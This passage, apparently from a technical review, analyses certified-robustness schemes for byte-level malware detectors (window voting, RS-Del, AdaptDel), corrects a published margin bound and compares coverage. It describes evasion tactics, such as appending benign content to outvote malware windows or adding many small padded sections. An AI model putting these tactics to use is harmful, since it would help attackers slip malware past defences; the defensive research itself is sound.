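For example, a file has ten 512-byte windows, the last of which holds only 500 bytes of content. The classifier labels six windows malware and four benign. If an attacker appends 100 bytes, Δ = ⌈100/512⌉ + 1 = 2. Since 6 ≥ 4 + 2, the theorem certifies the malware verdict.

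The first 12 appended bytes fill the last window, and the other 88 start a new one. If the last window voted malware before, the votes can change as follows:

| Stage | Malware votes | Benign votes |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | 6 | 4 |
| The last existing window flips | 5 | 5 |
| The new window votes benign | 5 | 6 |

The verdict is now benign, even though the theorem certified that it would stay malware.

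If the file ends with a section, the preprocessing step keeps appended bytes out of the existing windows, because the detector pads that section with zeros to a full window. But an attacker who enlarges a section can replace the zeros in its last window. Data stored after the last section can also end partway through a window, because it doesn't belong to any section.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Gibert and colleagues show that the number of votes for each class changes by at most Δ, and conclude that a margin of Δ is enough. But the margin is the difference between two vote counts, so this alone only proves that the margin changes by at most 2Δ.

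A margin of 2Δ would be safe but larger than necessary. To find the right value, let r be the number of unused bytes in the last window before the payload. There are three cases:

- If r = 0, the payload alters no existing window and creates ⌈p/w⌉ new ones. The margin shrinks by at most ⌈p/w⌉.
- If the payload fits into the unused space, it alters one existing window and creates none. The margin shrinks by at most 2.
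- If the payload fills the space and runs over, it alters one existing window and creates ⌈(p − r)/w⌉ new ones. The margin shrinks by at most ⌈(p − r)/w⌉ + 2.

The loss is never more than ⌈p/w⌉ + 2, so a malware verdict is safe if

n_m ≥ n_b + ⌈p/w⌉ + 2.

For a benign verdict, n_b must be strictly greater than n_m + ⌈p/w⌉ + 2. Several payloads can each alter a different existing window, so the defender has to add ⌈p/w⌉ + 2 for each payload.

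The theorem can therefore be wrong only about files that have exactly the margin it requires. With 100 added bytes and 512-byte windows, an error also requires the file's last window to have between 1 and 99 unused bytes. If it has 100 or more, the payload creates no new window, and if it has none, the payload changes no existing window.

The corrected bound also applies to removing bytes, which matters because the defender receives the edited file. Adding p bytes changes the margin by at most ⌈p/w⌉ + 2, so removing them does too. If the detector labels a received file benign with a margin above that bound, the file can't be malware that the detector would have flagged before someone added up to p bytes in one of the permitted places. The published theorem covers only adding bytes to a known original.

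No corrected version appears to have come out. Gibert's website lists the 2024 paper only as a preprint. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De) Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024) describes a different scheme, in which the detector votes over a sample of adjacent windows.

### Certified accuracy for added content

Gibert and colleagues calculated certified accuracy on BODMAS using the theorem's original margin. Their results for patches can be used to bound the effect of correcting it. A patch half the payload's length needs a margin of 2⌈p/(2w)⌉ + 2, which is never smaller than ⌈p/w⌉ + 2, so any file certified against that patch also meets the corrected condition for the payload. If both sets of results come from the same votes, the corrected certified accuracy lies between the published figures for the patch and the payload.

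The table gives these ranges for MalConv. The second column gives the approximate majority that a file with many windows needs. This is 50% of the votes, plus half the payload's size as a percentage of the original file's size.

| Payload, share of file | Majority needed | Certified accuracy, w = 512 | Certified accuracy, w = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 94.77–94.94% | 91.51–93.50% |
| 20% | 60% | 93.49–93.68% | 89.77–92.18% |
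| 50% | 75% | 85.15–85.57% | 79.48–83.62% |
| 80% | 90% | 62.49–65.08% | 49.06–58.11% |
| 90% | 95% | 40.26–43.06% | 25.34–32.04% |
| 100% | Impossible | 0% | 0% |

The upper end of each range is the published figure. With 512-byte windows, the correction lowers that figure by less than half a point for payloads of up to 50 per cent of the file and by at most 2.8 points at 90 per cent. The reduction can be larger with 4,096-byte windows, where short files have few votes.

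The detector can tolerate about twice as many added bytes as overwritten ones. It certifies roughly 85 per cent of files against either an overwritten patch covering a quarter of the file or an added payload half the file's length.

As with patches, the choice of network made little difference for most payloads. At a payload of 90 per cent, MalConvGCT with 1,024-byte windows had the best published result, certifying 48.04 per cent of files. AvastConv with 512-byte windows certified 95.03 per cent of files at a payload of 10 per cent and 41.96 per cent at a payload of 90 per cent, both close to MalConv's results. Smaller windows weren't always better. At a payload of 50 per cent, AvastConv certified 86.96 per cent of files with 2,048-byte windows and 85.49 per cent with 512-byte windows.

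### Outvoting the original program

Certified accuracy reaches zero when the payload is 100 per cent of the original file's size, because the payload can then add as many votes as the original file had. Even if every original window is classified as malware, a slightly longer payload can outvote them. A better base classifier can't solve this, since a unanimous vote is already the best possible result.

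For most files, an attacker needs to add less. Suppose a 100 KB program has 200 windows, of which 150 vote malware and 50 benign. Adding 101 benign windows, or about 50 KB, changes the verdict to benign by 151 votes to 150. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network, because they can copy content from ordinary programs, which the base classifier will mostly call benign. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and in their own test accuracy fell sharply once the payload was as long as the original file.

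Payloads of this size are realistic. Huang and colleagues measured a benign-section attack whose median edit distance was more than twice the length of the largest file in the BODMAS experiment. But such an attack makes the file much larger, which may attract attention.

DRSM's fixed input size limits how many votes an attacker can add, but this mainly protects long programs. A program that fills only one or two of DRSM-24's windows leaves more than 20 for the attacker to fill.

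Gibert and colleagues suggest that future work could look for added content and remove it before the vote. Their plots of window scores might help an analyst find it. In their examples, files from the same malware family have similar score patterns, so a long benign stretch after a familiar pattern could stand out. But a legitimate installer can contain such a stretch too, so it isn't proof of an attack.

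### Headers that the attacker can edit

To align the sections, the detector reads where each one begins and ends from the section table, which the attacker can edit. If the attacker changes a section's stated size or position in a way that Windows tolerates, the detector may put its padding somewhere else. The later windows would then hold different bytes, just as they would without alignment.

Windows has to be able to load the program, so the attacker can't enter arbitrary header values. But tools don't always read the format the same way, and Saha and colleagues tested their detector against an attack by Nisi and co-authors that exploits such discrepancies. For the injection certificate to hold, the defender would need to show that no usable header change can move the boundaries of the existing sections, which Gibert and colleagues don't do.

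Injection also changes the headers. A new section needs an entry in the section table, and enlarging a section changes its recorded size and the positions of the sections after it. The theorem assumes that the edited file differs from the original only in the payload, which is true of appending after the last section but not of these edits.

The defender can allow for the header changes by adding two votes to the required margin for each header window they touch. A new section starts in its own window, so adding one changes no existing content outside the header. The required margin is then ⌈p/w⌉ + 2 if the header changes stay within one window, the same as the corrected margin above, and ⌈p/w⌉ + 4 if they touch two. Enlarging an existing section can also flip the vote of that section's last window, which adds another two votes to the margin.

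Alignment gives very small sections disproportionate influence because it pads each one to at least one full window. A program of about 400 KB might have 100 windows of 4,096 bytes after alignment, with 60 votes for malware and 40 for benign. If an attacker adds 21 sections of 512 bytes each, the detector pads them into 21 more windows. If all 21 vote benign, the detector classifies the program as benign by 61 votes to 60. The new sections contain only 10.5 KB, less than 3 per cent of the original file. A single appended payload would need just over 80 KB to gain as many votes.

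The theorem's rule for several payloads doesn't certify this file, since it requires a margin of 42 votes and the file has 20. The same file would be certified against 10.5 KB appended in one piece. The certified accuracies in the table are for a single payload, so they give no guarantee against an attacker who splits a payload into many small sections.

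## Certifying edit distance by random deletion

Window certificates depend on where an edit falls, because one inserted byte can push everything after it into different windows. RS-Del doesn't use windows, and its certificate depends only on how many bytes the attacker inserts, deletes or substitutes. It therefore covers edits scattered anywhere in the file, including the headers. Its drawback is a small certified radius, with a median of 137 bytes at the deletion rate that Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) favour in the final version of their paper, *RS-Del*.

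### The procedure

RS-Del produces a verdict and a certificate in five steps.

1. It deletes each byte of the file with probability p_del, independently of the others. The remaining bytes close up and keep their order. Repeating this gives 1,000 copies.
2. The base classifier votes on every copy, and the class with more votes becomes the verdict.
3. The detector draws 4,000 new copies and counts the votes for that verdict.
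4. From this count it computes μ, the lower confidence bound on the share of all possible copies that vote for the verdict, with α = 0.05.
5. If μ is below one half, the detector abstains. Otherwise it computes a certified radius from μ and p_del.

The third step needs new copies because a class can win the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would then overstate its share. Abstentions are rare. On Sleipnir2, RS-Del abstained on 0.2 per cent of test files at a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent and on 3.4 per cent at 99.9 per cent.

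At a 99.5 per cent deletion rate, a 1 MB file leaves copies of about 5,240 bytes, and a 10 KB file leaves copies of about 51. Two neighbouring bytes in a copy were on average 200 bytes apart in the file. A network trained on whole files generally does badly on such input, so Huang and colleagues train MalConv from the start on copies with bytes randomly deleted. During training they keep at least 500 bytes of each file, enough to fill one of MalConv's blocks. They drop this rule when certifying, because the proof only holds if every byte has the same chance of deletion.

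### Why deletions are enough

The detector only deletes bytes, but its certificate covers attackers who insert and substitute them. The proof only requires the original and edited files to produce many of the same copies when bytes are deleted at random.

If the attacker inserts one byte, every copy from which the detector deletes that byte could equally have come from the original file. The same is true of a substituted byte, because deleting it leaves the same copy as deleting the byte it replaced from the original.

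### Deriving the bound

Let x be the original file, with n bytes, and x′ the edited file, with n′ bytes. The derivation treats μ as the exact share of x's copies that receive the verdict. Replacing μ with a lower bound cannot increase the radius, so the result still holds if the bound is valid.

A common subsequence of two files x and x′ is a series of bytes that appears in both in the same order, possibly with gaps. Let c be the length of the longest one. If x is ABCD and x′ is AXCDE, the longest common subsequence is ACD, so c = 3.

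Each selection of bytes from the common subsequence matches one pattern of deletions in x with one in x′. For example, deleting B and C from x leaves AD, and so does deleting X, C and E from x′. The base classifier gives both copies the same vote because they are identical. The pattern has probability p_del²(1 − p_del)² in x and p_del³(1 − p_del)² in x′. Matched patterns keep the same number of bytes, so the probability in x′ is always p_del^(n′ − n) times the probability in x.

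**Count the votes that carry over.** A pattern in x has a match if it deletes all n − c bytes outside the common subsequence, which happens with probability p_del^(n − c). The other patterns have a total probability of 1 − p_del^(n − c). In the worst case, they all vote for the verdict, and the matched patterns supply only the rest of μ, which is

μ − 1 + p_del^(n − c).

**Move to the edited file.** Multiplying by the constant factor gives the matched votes in x′. The proof assumes that every other copy of x′ votes against the verdict, so the verdict's share in x′ is at least

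p_del^(n′ − n) · (μ − 1 + p_del^(n − c)).

One line of the proof in the paper's appendix has a minus sign before the last term, but the plus sign in the theorem is correct.

**Express this in edits.** If the attacker makes i insertions, d deletions and s substitutions, the length changes by i − d, and at least n − d − s original bytes stay in common. The verdict's share in x′ is then at least

p_del^(i − d) · (μ − 1 + p_del^(d + s)).

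**Find the worst mix.** For a total of r edits, this expression is smallest when all of them are substitutions, because a substitution both removes an original byte and adds a new one. For any mix of r edits, the share is therefore at least

μ − 1 + p_del^r.

The verdict stands as long as this is no smaller than ν, the share of votes that the verdict needs. By default ν is 1/2. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

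r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

The default condition is equivalent to μ ≥ 1/2 + (1 − p_del^r). The term in brackets is the share of copies in which at least one of r substituted bytes survives. As with window voting, the detector needs half of the votes plus the share that the attacker can affect.

At a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent, at least one of 128 substituted bytes survives in 47.4 per cent of the copies, so a file needs at least 97.4 per cent of the votes to be certified against that many substitutions. Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91 per cent at this radius on Sleipnir2. They also ran a commercial set of YARA rules, which are hand-written patterns for recognising malware, on a sample from VTFeed. In 83 per cent of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could evade most of those rules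 with fewer edits than the certificate covers.

### Why the usual proof doesn't work here

Most smoothing certificates use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result on the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. The argument ranks all possible copies by how much more likely they are to come from the edited input than from the original. It then assigns the votes against the verdict to the copies at the top of the ranking, which gives the exact worst case for any base classifier.

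The ranking follows from a simple formula for random noise on images, but it is harder to compute for deletion because the probability of a copy depends on how many ways the file can produce it. For example, the file AAB yields the copy AB in two ways, since either A can be deleted. A real file can produce the same copy in a vast number of ways, and the defender would need these counts for every possible copy of every file within the radius.

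Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by counting deletion patterns instead of copies. They don't claim that the resulting bound is the best possible. For example, it doesn't account for copies of the edited file that contain an inserted byte but are still identical to some copy of the original.

### If the attacker only inserts or only deletes

The general bound gives larger radii for attackers with fewer options. If the attacker only inserts bytes, the verdict's share is at least p_del^i · μ, and the radius is

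⌊log(ν / μ) / log p_del⌋.

If the attacker only deletes bytes, the share is at least 1 − (1 − μ) / p_del^d, and the radius is

⌊log((1 − μ) / (1 − ν)) / log p_del⌋.

If p_del is 0.995 and all 1,000 copies vote malware, the lower bound μ at α = 0.05 satisfies μ^1000 = 0.05, so μ is about 0.997. For mixed edits, log(0.503) / log(0.995) is 137.1, which gives a radius of 137 bytes. The radius is also 137 bytes for insertions alone, but 1,021 bytes for deletions alone.

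The next table shows how the three radii depend on μ at this deletion rate. The edits are changes to the file that the detector certifies.

| μ | Any mix of edits | Insertions only | Deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21 | 36 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 57 | 80 | 138 |
| 0.90 | 101 | 117 | 321 |
| 0.99 | 134 | 136 | 780 |
| 0.997 | 137 | 137 | 1,021 |

An attacker's deletions do so little damage because they create no new copies. Every copy of the shortened file is also a copy of the full file from which the detector happened to delete the same bytes. If the attacker removes 1,021 bytes, about 0.6 per cent of the full file's copies lack all of them. The detector votes against the verdict on at most 0.3 per cent of the full file's copies, so even if all of those were among the 0.6 per cent, they would account for no more than half of the shortened file's votes.

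The table of formulas in *RS-Del* is easy to misread because its edits run from the altered file back to the original, while the paper describes the attacker's edits in the opposite direction. The insertion row therefore covers an attacker who deletes bytes, and the deletion row covers one who inserts them. Using the insertion row for an attacker who inserts bytes would give a radius of 1,021 bytes instead of 137. A guarantee at that larger radius is impossible, because after 1,021 insertions only about 0.6 per cent of the copies would contain none of the new bytes.

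### Certifying a received file

A certificate for a received file covers the edits that would turn it back into the original. If the attacker only inserted bytes, those edits are deletions, so the deletion formula applies. If 1,000 copies of the received file are all classified as benign, then with 95 per cent confidence the file is not malware that the detector would have flagged before someone inserted up to 1,021 bytes.

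The general bound covers a few substitutions as well as insertions, which matters because most injections change the headers. With the same 1,000 votes, the defender can rule out an attack that substituted 20 header bytes and inserted more than 970 others.

These larger radii depend on when the detector cuts long files to MalConv's 2 MB limit. Truncating each copy after the deletions leaves them valid, because truncation is then part of the base classifier. If the detector truncates the file first, every byte inserted into a longer file also pushes one byte past the limit, so each insertion counts as a substitution in the bound. The radius for mixed edits still holds, but the radius for deletions alone doesn't.

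### The deletion rate caps the radius

The certified radius for mixed edits can't exceed log(1/2) / log p_del, even if the classifier gives the same verdict on every possible copy, because at that radius half of the copies contain an edited byte. The table compares this limit with the median radius on Sleipnir2.

| Deletion rate | Bytes left of a 1 MB file | Ceiling (bytes) | Median certified radius (bytes) |
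|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 104,858 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 52,429 | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 31,457 | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 10,486 | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 5,243 | 138 | 137 |
| 99.9% | 1,049 | 692 | 688 |

On VTFeed, the median radii at deletion rates of 97 and 99 per cent are also 22 and 68 bytes. For most files, the radius therefore depends on the deletion rate and very little on the file itself.

At a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent, 4,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 137 bytes. Certifying 138 would take more than 4,200 unanimous votes. By the exact binomial bound, a radius of 137 means that at most six of the 4,000 copies voted against the verdict. At 99.9 per cent, the median radius of 688 bytes corresponds to three or four opposing votes, but clean accuracy falls sharply at that rate.

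A better base classifier would therefore barely enlarge the median radius. Much larger radii require deleting more bytes, because the ceiling on the radius is always about 0.69 times the file's length divided by the number of surviving bytes. To certify an original 1 MB file against 10,000 inserted bytes, the detector would have to keep only about 73 of the file's bytes, less than a sixth of one MalConv block.

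The deletions-only radius has no such ceiling. At a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent, it grows from 1,021 bytes with 1,000 unanimous votes to 1,297 with 4,000. Huang and colleagues measured only the radii for mixed edits and for substitutions, but their figures allow an estimate of the deletions-only radius. The median radius for benign files was also 137 bytes, so at least half of them had six or fewer votes against the verdict, few enough to rule out more than 1,000 inserted bytes in a received file.

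Ruling out 10,000 inserted bytes this way would take a lot of computation, because at a deletion rate of 99.9 per cent it would require about 133,000 unanimous votes on each file.

### Shifting the decision threshold

Attackers usually want malware to look benign and have little reason to do the opposite. The defender can therefore lower the share of votes needed for a malware verdict, which makes malware harder to disguise. If 5 per cent of the votes are enough, ν is 0.05 for malware and 0.95 for benign files. The radius formula stays the same.

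Huang and colleagues tested this on Sleipnir2 at a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent. For each setting, they adjusted the base classifier's threshold so that the smoothed detector flagged 0.5 per cent of benign files. The ceilings are in brackets.

| Votes needed for malware | Median radius, malware (bytes) | Median radius, benign (bytes) | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 (138) | 137 (138) | 6.8% |
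| 10% | 455 (459) | 20 (21) | 6.8% |
| 5% | 578 (597) | 10 (10) | 6.6% |
| 1% | 582 (918) | 1 (2) | 7.1% |
| 0.5% | 506 (1,057) | 0 (0) | 6.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 5 per cent raises the median radius for malware more than fourfold, with almost no effect on the share of malware missed. Lowering it further brings little gain. When a few malware votes are enough to flag a file, the base classifier has to cast them less often, or the detector would raise too many false alarms. The median malware file then gets fewer malware votes. Calculated from the radii, the lower bound μ on its share of malware votes falls from about 99.5 per cent at the 5 per cent threshold to about 95.6 per cent at the 1 per cent threshold.

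The larger radii show how many edits can be made to known malware without it escaping detection. Ruling out disguised malware depends on the benign radius, which is only 10 bytes for mixed edits at the 5 per cent threshold. The certificate is much stronger against insertions alone, where 4,000 unanimous benign votes would rule out 838 inserted bytes.

Adjustable thresholds also matter for fair comparisons. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compare 30 malware detectors in their benchmark, *EXE-Bench*. They set the non-certifiable detectors to a false positive rate of 1 per cent but leave the certifiable ones at a plain majority vote, arguing that tuning might interfere with the certificates. Tuning wouldn't interfere with RS-Del's certificates as long as the defender fixes the thresholds in advance, because the proof allows any value of ν and any base classifier, including one whose own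 threshold has been changed.

One formula in *RS-Del* can give too large a radius when the threshold ν is below 1/2. For an attacker who can insert and delete but not substitute, the paper's table gives log(ν / μ) / log p_del, which is the insertions-only radius. The correct radius is the smaller of the insertions-only and deletions-only radii. The formula is safe at ν = 1/2 because the insertions-only radius is never the larger one there.

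The formula fails on the following example, which is not from the paper. Suppose a file contains exactly 500 bytes of a particular value, and the base classifier flags a copy if and only if at least one of them survives. At a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent, it flags 91.8 per cent of the copies. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the formula certifies 580 edits, but deleting the 500 bytes removes every malware vote. The published results don't use this formula, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

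### Counting edits by machine instruction

The proof works for any sequence, so its units don't have to be bytes. Huang and colleagues also tested a version that deletes whole machine instructions. They used Ghidra, a disassembler that translates a program's bytes back into instructions, to find where each instruction begins and ends. In one of their examples, the three bytes of an instruction that subtracts a number from a register are kept or deleted together, and replacing all three counts as one edit. Bytes outside the recognised instructions, such as headers and data, remain separate units.

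The maximum certifiable radius depends only on the deletion rate, so the radii hardly change. The median radius is again 137 at a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent and rises from 688 to 689 at 99.9 per cent. However, each edit can now cover several bytes, which helps most against attacks that rewrite code.

The gain is probably small for other attacks. Judging by the median radii relative to sequence length, grouping the bytes shortened a typical sequence by only about 2 to 12 per cent at deletion rates up to 99.5 per cent. Most bytes in these files apparently didn't belong to a recognised instruction.

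The certificate also counts edits between the two lists of instructions that the disassembler produces. Instructions in Windows programs vary in length, so changing one byte can shift the boundaries of later instructions and could count as several instruction edits. To state the guarantee in bytes, a defender would first have to bound how many instruction edits one changed byte can cause.

### Hiding bytes instead of deleting them

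Before RS-Del, the closest alternative was randomized ablation, Levine and Feizi's method of hiding a random selection of pixels. Huang and colleagues adapted it to executables by replacing a fixed share of the bytes, p_ab, with a "hidden" value. The resulting copies keep the file's length and the position of every visible byte.

This method certifies only substitutions. The certified radius is measured in Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two files of equal length differ. If a copy shows k of the file's n bytes, the verdict's share after r substitutions is at least

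μ − 1 + C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bytes out of n. The fraction is the probability that none of the r altered bytes is visible. It has the same role as p_del^r in RS-Del.

The argument fails for insertions because an insertion moves all later bytes to new positions, so two copies with the same visible bytes no longer give the network the same input. RS-Del can cover insertions because deletion removes the positions along with the bytes.

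With equal deletion and hiding rates, RS-Del also had higher certified accuracy against substitutions alone at every radius on Sleipnir2. Huang and colleagues prove that its bound is at least as good when both methods have the same μ, but the difference is far too small to explain the result. For a file of one million bytes, 137 substitutions and a rate of 99.5 per cent, p_del^r and the ablation fraction differ by less than one part in 20,000. The more likely reason is that the network learned more slowly from copies made up almost entirely of hidden bytes, and reached a worse final loss even after Huang and colleagues adjusted the training to help it.

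No method can certify a larger radius for ablation from μ alone. Huang and colleagues take RS-Del's better results as a sign that its bound is close to the best possible. This is plausible for substitutions, but the comparison gives no evidence about insertions or deletions, which ablation doesn't cover.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) introduces LipsLev, a later method that gives deterministic certificates for text classifiers without sampling. In tests on text, RS-Del lost much more clean accuracy than LipsLev and took longer, but it certified more of the short film-review sentences in the SST-2 dataset. RS-Del also works with any network, while LipsLev restricts the architecture.

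### Deletion rates that depend on length

RS-Del uses the same deletion rate for every file, although long files can spare more bytes than short ones. At a rate of 99.5 per cent, a 10 KB program keeps about 51 bytes and a 2 MB program about 10,500, but the certified edit distance cannot exceed 138 bytes for either.

Members of the same group have since worked on this problem for text. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends random deletion from two classes to many, still with a fixed rate. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the length of the input:

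deletion rate = max(p_lb, 1 − k / length).

Here p_lb is a minimum rate, and k is the average number of words that a long text keeps. Once a text is long enough for the second term to apply, its copies have about k words regardless of its length, so the upper limit on the radius grows roughly in proportion to the text's length.

The proof becomes harder because inserting or deleting words changes the length and therefore the deletion rate. Matched deletion patterns now differ by a factor that depends on how many words survive, rather than by a constant. To find the worst case, AdaptDel must identify the matched copies whose loss would most help the attacker. This is a knapsack problem, and solving it greedily gives a valid bound. The certification algorithm then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to the radius. With a fixed deletion rate, the result matches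 RS-Del's bound except for a term typically below 10^-7.

On a dataset of unreliable news articles, the mean certified radius was 4.94 words with a fixed deletion rate and 5.65 with AdaptDel. A version that also tunes k separately for each length range reached 10.69 words, but its clean accuracy was 95.09 per cent, compared with 98.20 per cent for the fixed rate.

These experiments cover four text datasets and no malware. Executables vary in length far more than news articles do, so the potential gain is larger. If a detector kept about 5,000 bytes of every file, it could certify at most 13 byte substitutions for a 100 KB program, 145 for a 1 MB program and 290 for a 2 MB program. The short program would have a much smaller radius than at a fixed deletion rate of 99.5 per cent, but its copies would contain almost ten times as many bytes. Whether the base classifier would benefit from the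 extra bytes is untested.

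## Matching the certificate to the edits it must cover

Window voting measures an attack by the number of windows it changes, while RS-Del measures it by the number of bytes. A certificate for a 400,000-byte patch may not cover even a single byte inserted in the wrong place, so it isn't simply 3,000 times better than one for 137 edits. A defender needs to know which kinds of edits each method covers and how quickly each kind reaches the certified limit.

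### Coverage by type of edit

In the table, "aligned windows" means the chunk-based smoothing of Gibert and colleagues, including the step that pads each section to a whole number of windows. "Covered" means that the proof holds for every edit of that kind within the file's budget.

| Attacker's edit | DRSM | Aligned windows | RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | Covered | Under conditions: section boundaries must not move | Covered |
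| Several patches | Under conditions: the defender must add up the windows | Under conditions: as for one patch | Covered |
| Append | Covered | Under conditions: needs the corrected margin | Covered |
| Injected block | Not covered, except near the end of the file | Under conditions: only between sections, at the end of one or in a new one, with extra votes for header changes | Covered |
| Scattered substitutions | Under conditions: the defender must count one window per byte | Under conditions: as for one patch | Covered |
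| Scattered insertions and deletions | Not covered | Not covered, except in short sections | Covered |
| Unit of the budget | Windows changed | Windows changed or added | Single-byte edits |
| Proof | Deterministic | Deterministic | Probabilistic, 95% confidence per file |

RS-Del covers insertions, deletions and substitutions, but it counts each edited byte separately. A 5,000-byte patch therefore uses 5,000 edits, far more than RS-Del can certify at any deletion rate that Huang and colleagues tested. If the file is divided into 512-byte windows instead, the same patch touches at most 11 of them.

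Most of the conditions for aligned windows arise because the detector relies on the section table, which the attacker can edit. DRSM and RS-Del don't read the section table.

### Two files compared

The examples are a 50 KB file and a 1 MB file, with 512-byte windows and 90 per cent of the windows voting malware. About 62 per cent of the BODMAS test files had at least 90 per cent of their windows voting for the correct class, so this majority is fairly typical. The append limits use the corrected margin, and the RS-Del limits are for a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent.

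| | 50 KB file | 1 MB file |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, malware to benign | 90 to 10 | 1,843 to 205 |
| Windows that can flip | 40 | 819 |
| Longest patch | 19,968 bytes | 418,816 bytes |
| Longest append | 39,936 bytes | 837,632 bytes |
| Scattered substitutions | 40 | 819 |
| RS-Del, any mix of edits | At most 138 | At most 138 |

In the larger file, flipping 819 windows leaves a tie at 1,024 votes each, which still means malware. A patch can straddle a window boundary, so the certificate covers patches up to 818 windows long, which is more than 400,000 bytes. Each scattered substitution changes only one window, but in the worst case they all hit different windows, so the certificate covers only 819 substitutions.

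The published formula for several patches would certify only half as many substitutions (20 and 409) because it counts two windows as affected even when a patch is a single byte.

Aligned windows cover a patch about 145 times as long as RS-Del does in the small file and about 3,000 times as long in the large one. For scattered substitutions, RS-Del certifies more in smaller files, but window voting overtakes it as file size grows. With 512-byte windows and a 90 per cent majority, window voting certifies 0.8 substitutions per KB of file, so it reaches RS-Del's ceiling of 138 at 345 windows, or about 173 KB.

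The crossover point depends on the share of windows that vote malware. It rises to 276 KB if only 75 per cent do and falls to 138 KB if all do. Larger windows favour RS-Del. With 4,096-byte windows, the file must be about 1.1 MB to match 138 substitutions, even if the vote is unanimous. DRSM-24 can never match that number, because it can tolerate at most 12 flipped windows.

Typical files seem to be somewhat above the crossover. Huang and colleagues report a median certified radius of 0.0555 per cent of file length on Sleipnir2. Since the radius is about 137 bytes for most files, this implies a median length of roughly 240 KB. The same calculation for VTFeed gives nearly 480 KB.

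### One inserted byte

If the attacker instead inserts one byte near the start of the 1 MB file, then without alignment all 2,048 windows can change. Window voting can't certify the verdict in that case, although it tolerated six times as many scattered substitutions as RS-Del. RS-Del counts the insertion as one edit, and its certificate can cover up to 138.

Alignment limits the damage to the section that receives the byte. The defender can treat everything after the inserted byte in that section as overwritten, and allow one more vote in case the section grows by a window. Header changes aside, the 1 MB file keeps its certificate if the affected part is at most 818 windows (409 KB), but the 50 KB file does so only if that part is at most 19.5 KB. An insertion at the start of a long code section therefore still defeats window voting.

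An attacker can shift the code without changing the file's length by inserting a byte at the start of the code and deleting a padding byte at the end. The Levenshtein distance is two, but a window certificate would have to cover a patch as long as the code, because everything in between moves by one position.

### The dispute over realistic attacks

Huang and colleagues criticise DRSM's single-patch assumption, which they say many published attacks can "readily" break. Saha and colleagues' own list of attacks supports this criticism. They test nine attacks and count four as changing one contiguous block, three as changing several blocks and two as rewriting instructions throughout the file. The certificate also doesn't cover one of the four single-block attacks, the DOS header extension. That leaves three attacks within DRSM's published guarantee, one that appends bytes and two that overwrite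 the DOS header.

The criticism is weaker against aligned windows. Filling slack space in several places amounts to several patches, which Gibert and colleagues' theorem covers. GAMMA, an attack that copies content from benign programs into malware, can put that content in new sections. Gibert and colleagues' work also covers this case if the defender allows for the header changes.

A patch certificate covers any edits inside a block, even rewritten instructions, as long as nothing outside the block moves. If the 1 MB program has 300 KB of code, an attacker can rewrite all of it in place without changing the malware verdict. The 50 KB program has this protection only if its code is no longer than 19.5 KB.

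RS-Del doesn't cover the typical code-rewriting attack either. Huang and colleagues cite the instruction-rewriting work of Lucas and colleagues to support their criticism, but they measured edit distances of tens of kilobytes for it. They acknowledge that four of the six attacks they tested produced files well outside the distance they could certify.

One defense of edit distance is that it roughly measures the attacker's effort, since an attack that makes small edits one at a time needs more iterations to make more of them. This is reasonable for attacks that rewrite instructions but much less convincing for those that add content, because copying 10,000 bytes from a benign program takes hardly more effort than copying 100.

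Gibert and colleagues object that a radius of 128 bytes is too small, because attacks usually involve thousands of bytes. Their tests use payloads of 1,024 to 4,096 bytes inserted after the headers, and 5,000 or 10,000 bytes placed in slack space and at the end of the file. All of these exceed 138 edits, and even at a deletion rate of 99.9 per cent, RS-Del can certify at most 692.

Some attacks make much smaller edits, though. Huang and colleagues note that two attacks on file headers have median edit distances below 128 bytes. Gibert and colleagues write that changing a few hundred bytes is enough to evade undefended and randomized detectors. RS-Del can certify edits of that size to known malware if the defender lowers the threshold for a malware verdict. At a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent, lowering the threshold raised the median certified radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes.

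Another problem with the objection is that RS-Del can give a received file a larger radius when the attacker mostly added bytes. Suppose RS-Del uses a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent and an ordinary majority vote, and classifies all 4,000 copies of a received file as benign. By the general bound, the defender can then rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that someone disguised detectable malware by inserting 1,024 bytes and substituting up to 93 others. This covers the smallest payload in Gibert and colleagues' tests, if the header changes stay within 93 bytes. It doesn't cover a 2,048-byte payload, because the limit is 1,297 inserted bytes even without substitutions.

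Gibert and colleagues have the stronger case, judging by the published attacks. Attacks commonly add thousands of bytes, but none of the nine that Saha and colleagues list is designed to insert bytes into the middle of a code or data section. The attack that extends the DOS header shifts the PE header, but headers usually fill only a few windows.

However, attackers designed most of these methods for undefended networks, so they had no reason to shift a section. A malware author with the source code can add an instruction and recompile, which shifts the rest of the code section. RS-Del may not cover this either, because jumps and addresses that span the new instruction also change. In a large program, these changes could easily exceed 138 bytes.

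### A certificate for extracted features

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) measures edits by their effect on the 2,381 EMBER features extracted from each file. It aims to certify a detector against metamorphic engines, which rewrite a program's code while preserving its behaviour. The classifier is LightGBM, a large set of decision trees.

The detector makes 50 copies of a file's feature list. In each copy it sets a fifth of the features to zero, in groups of about 50, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.3 to a tenth of the remaining features. The copies vote, and Giri and colleagues compute a lower confidence bound p on the winning class's share. They then state a certified radius of

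R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

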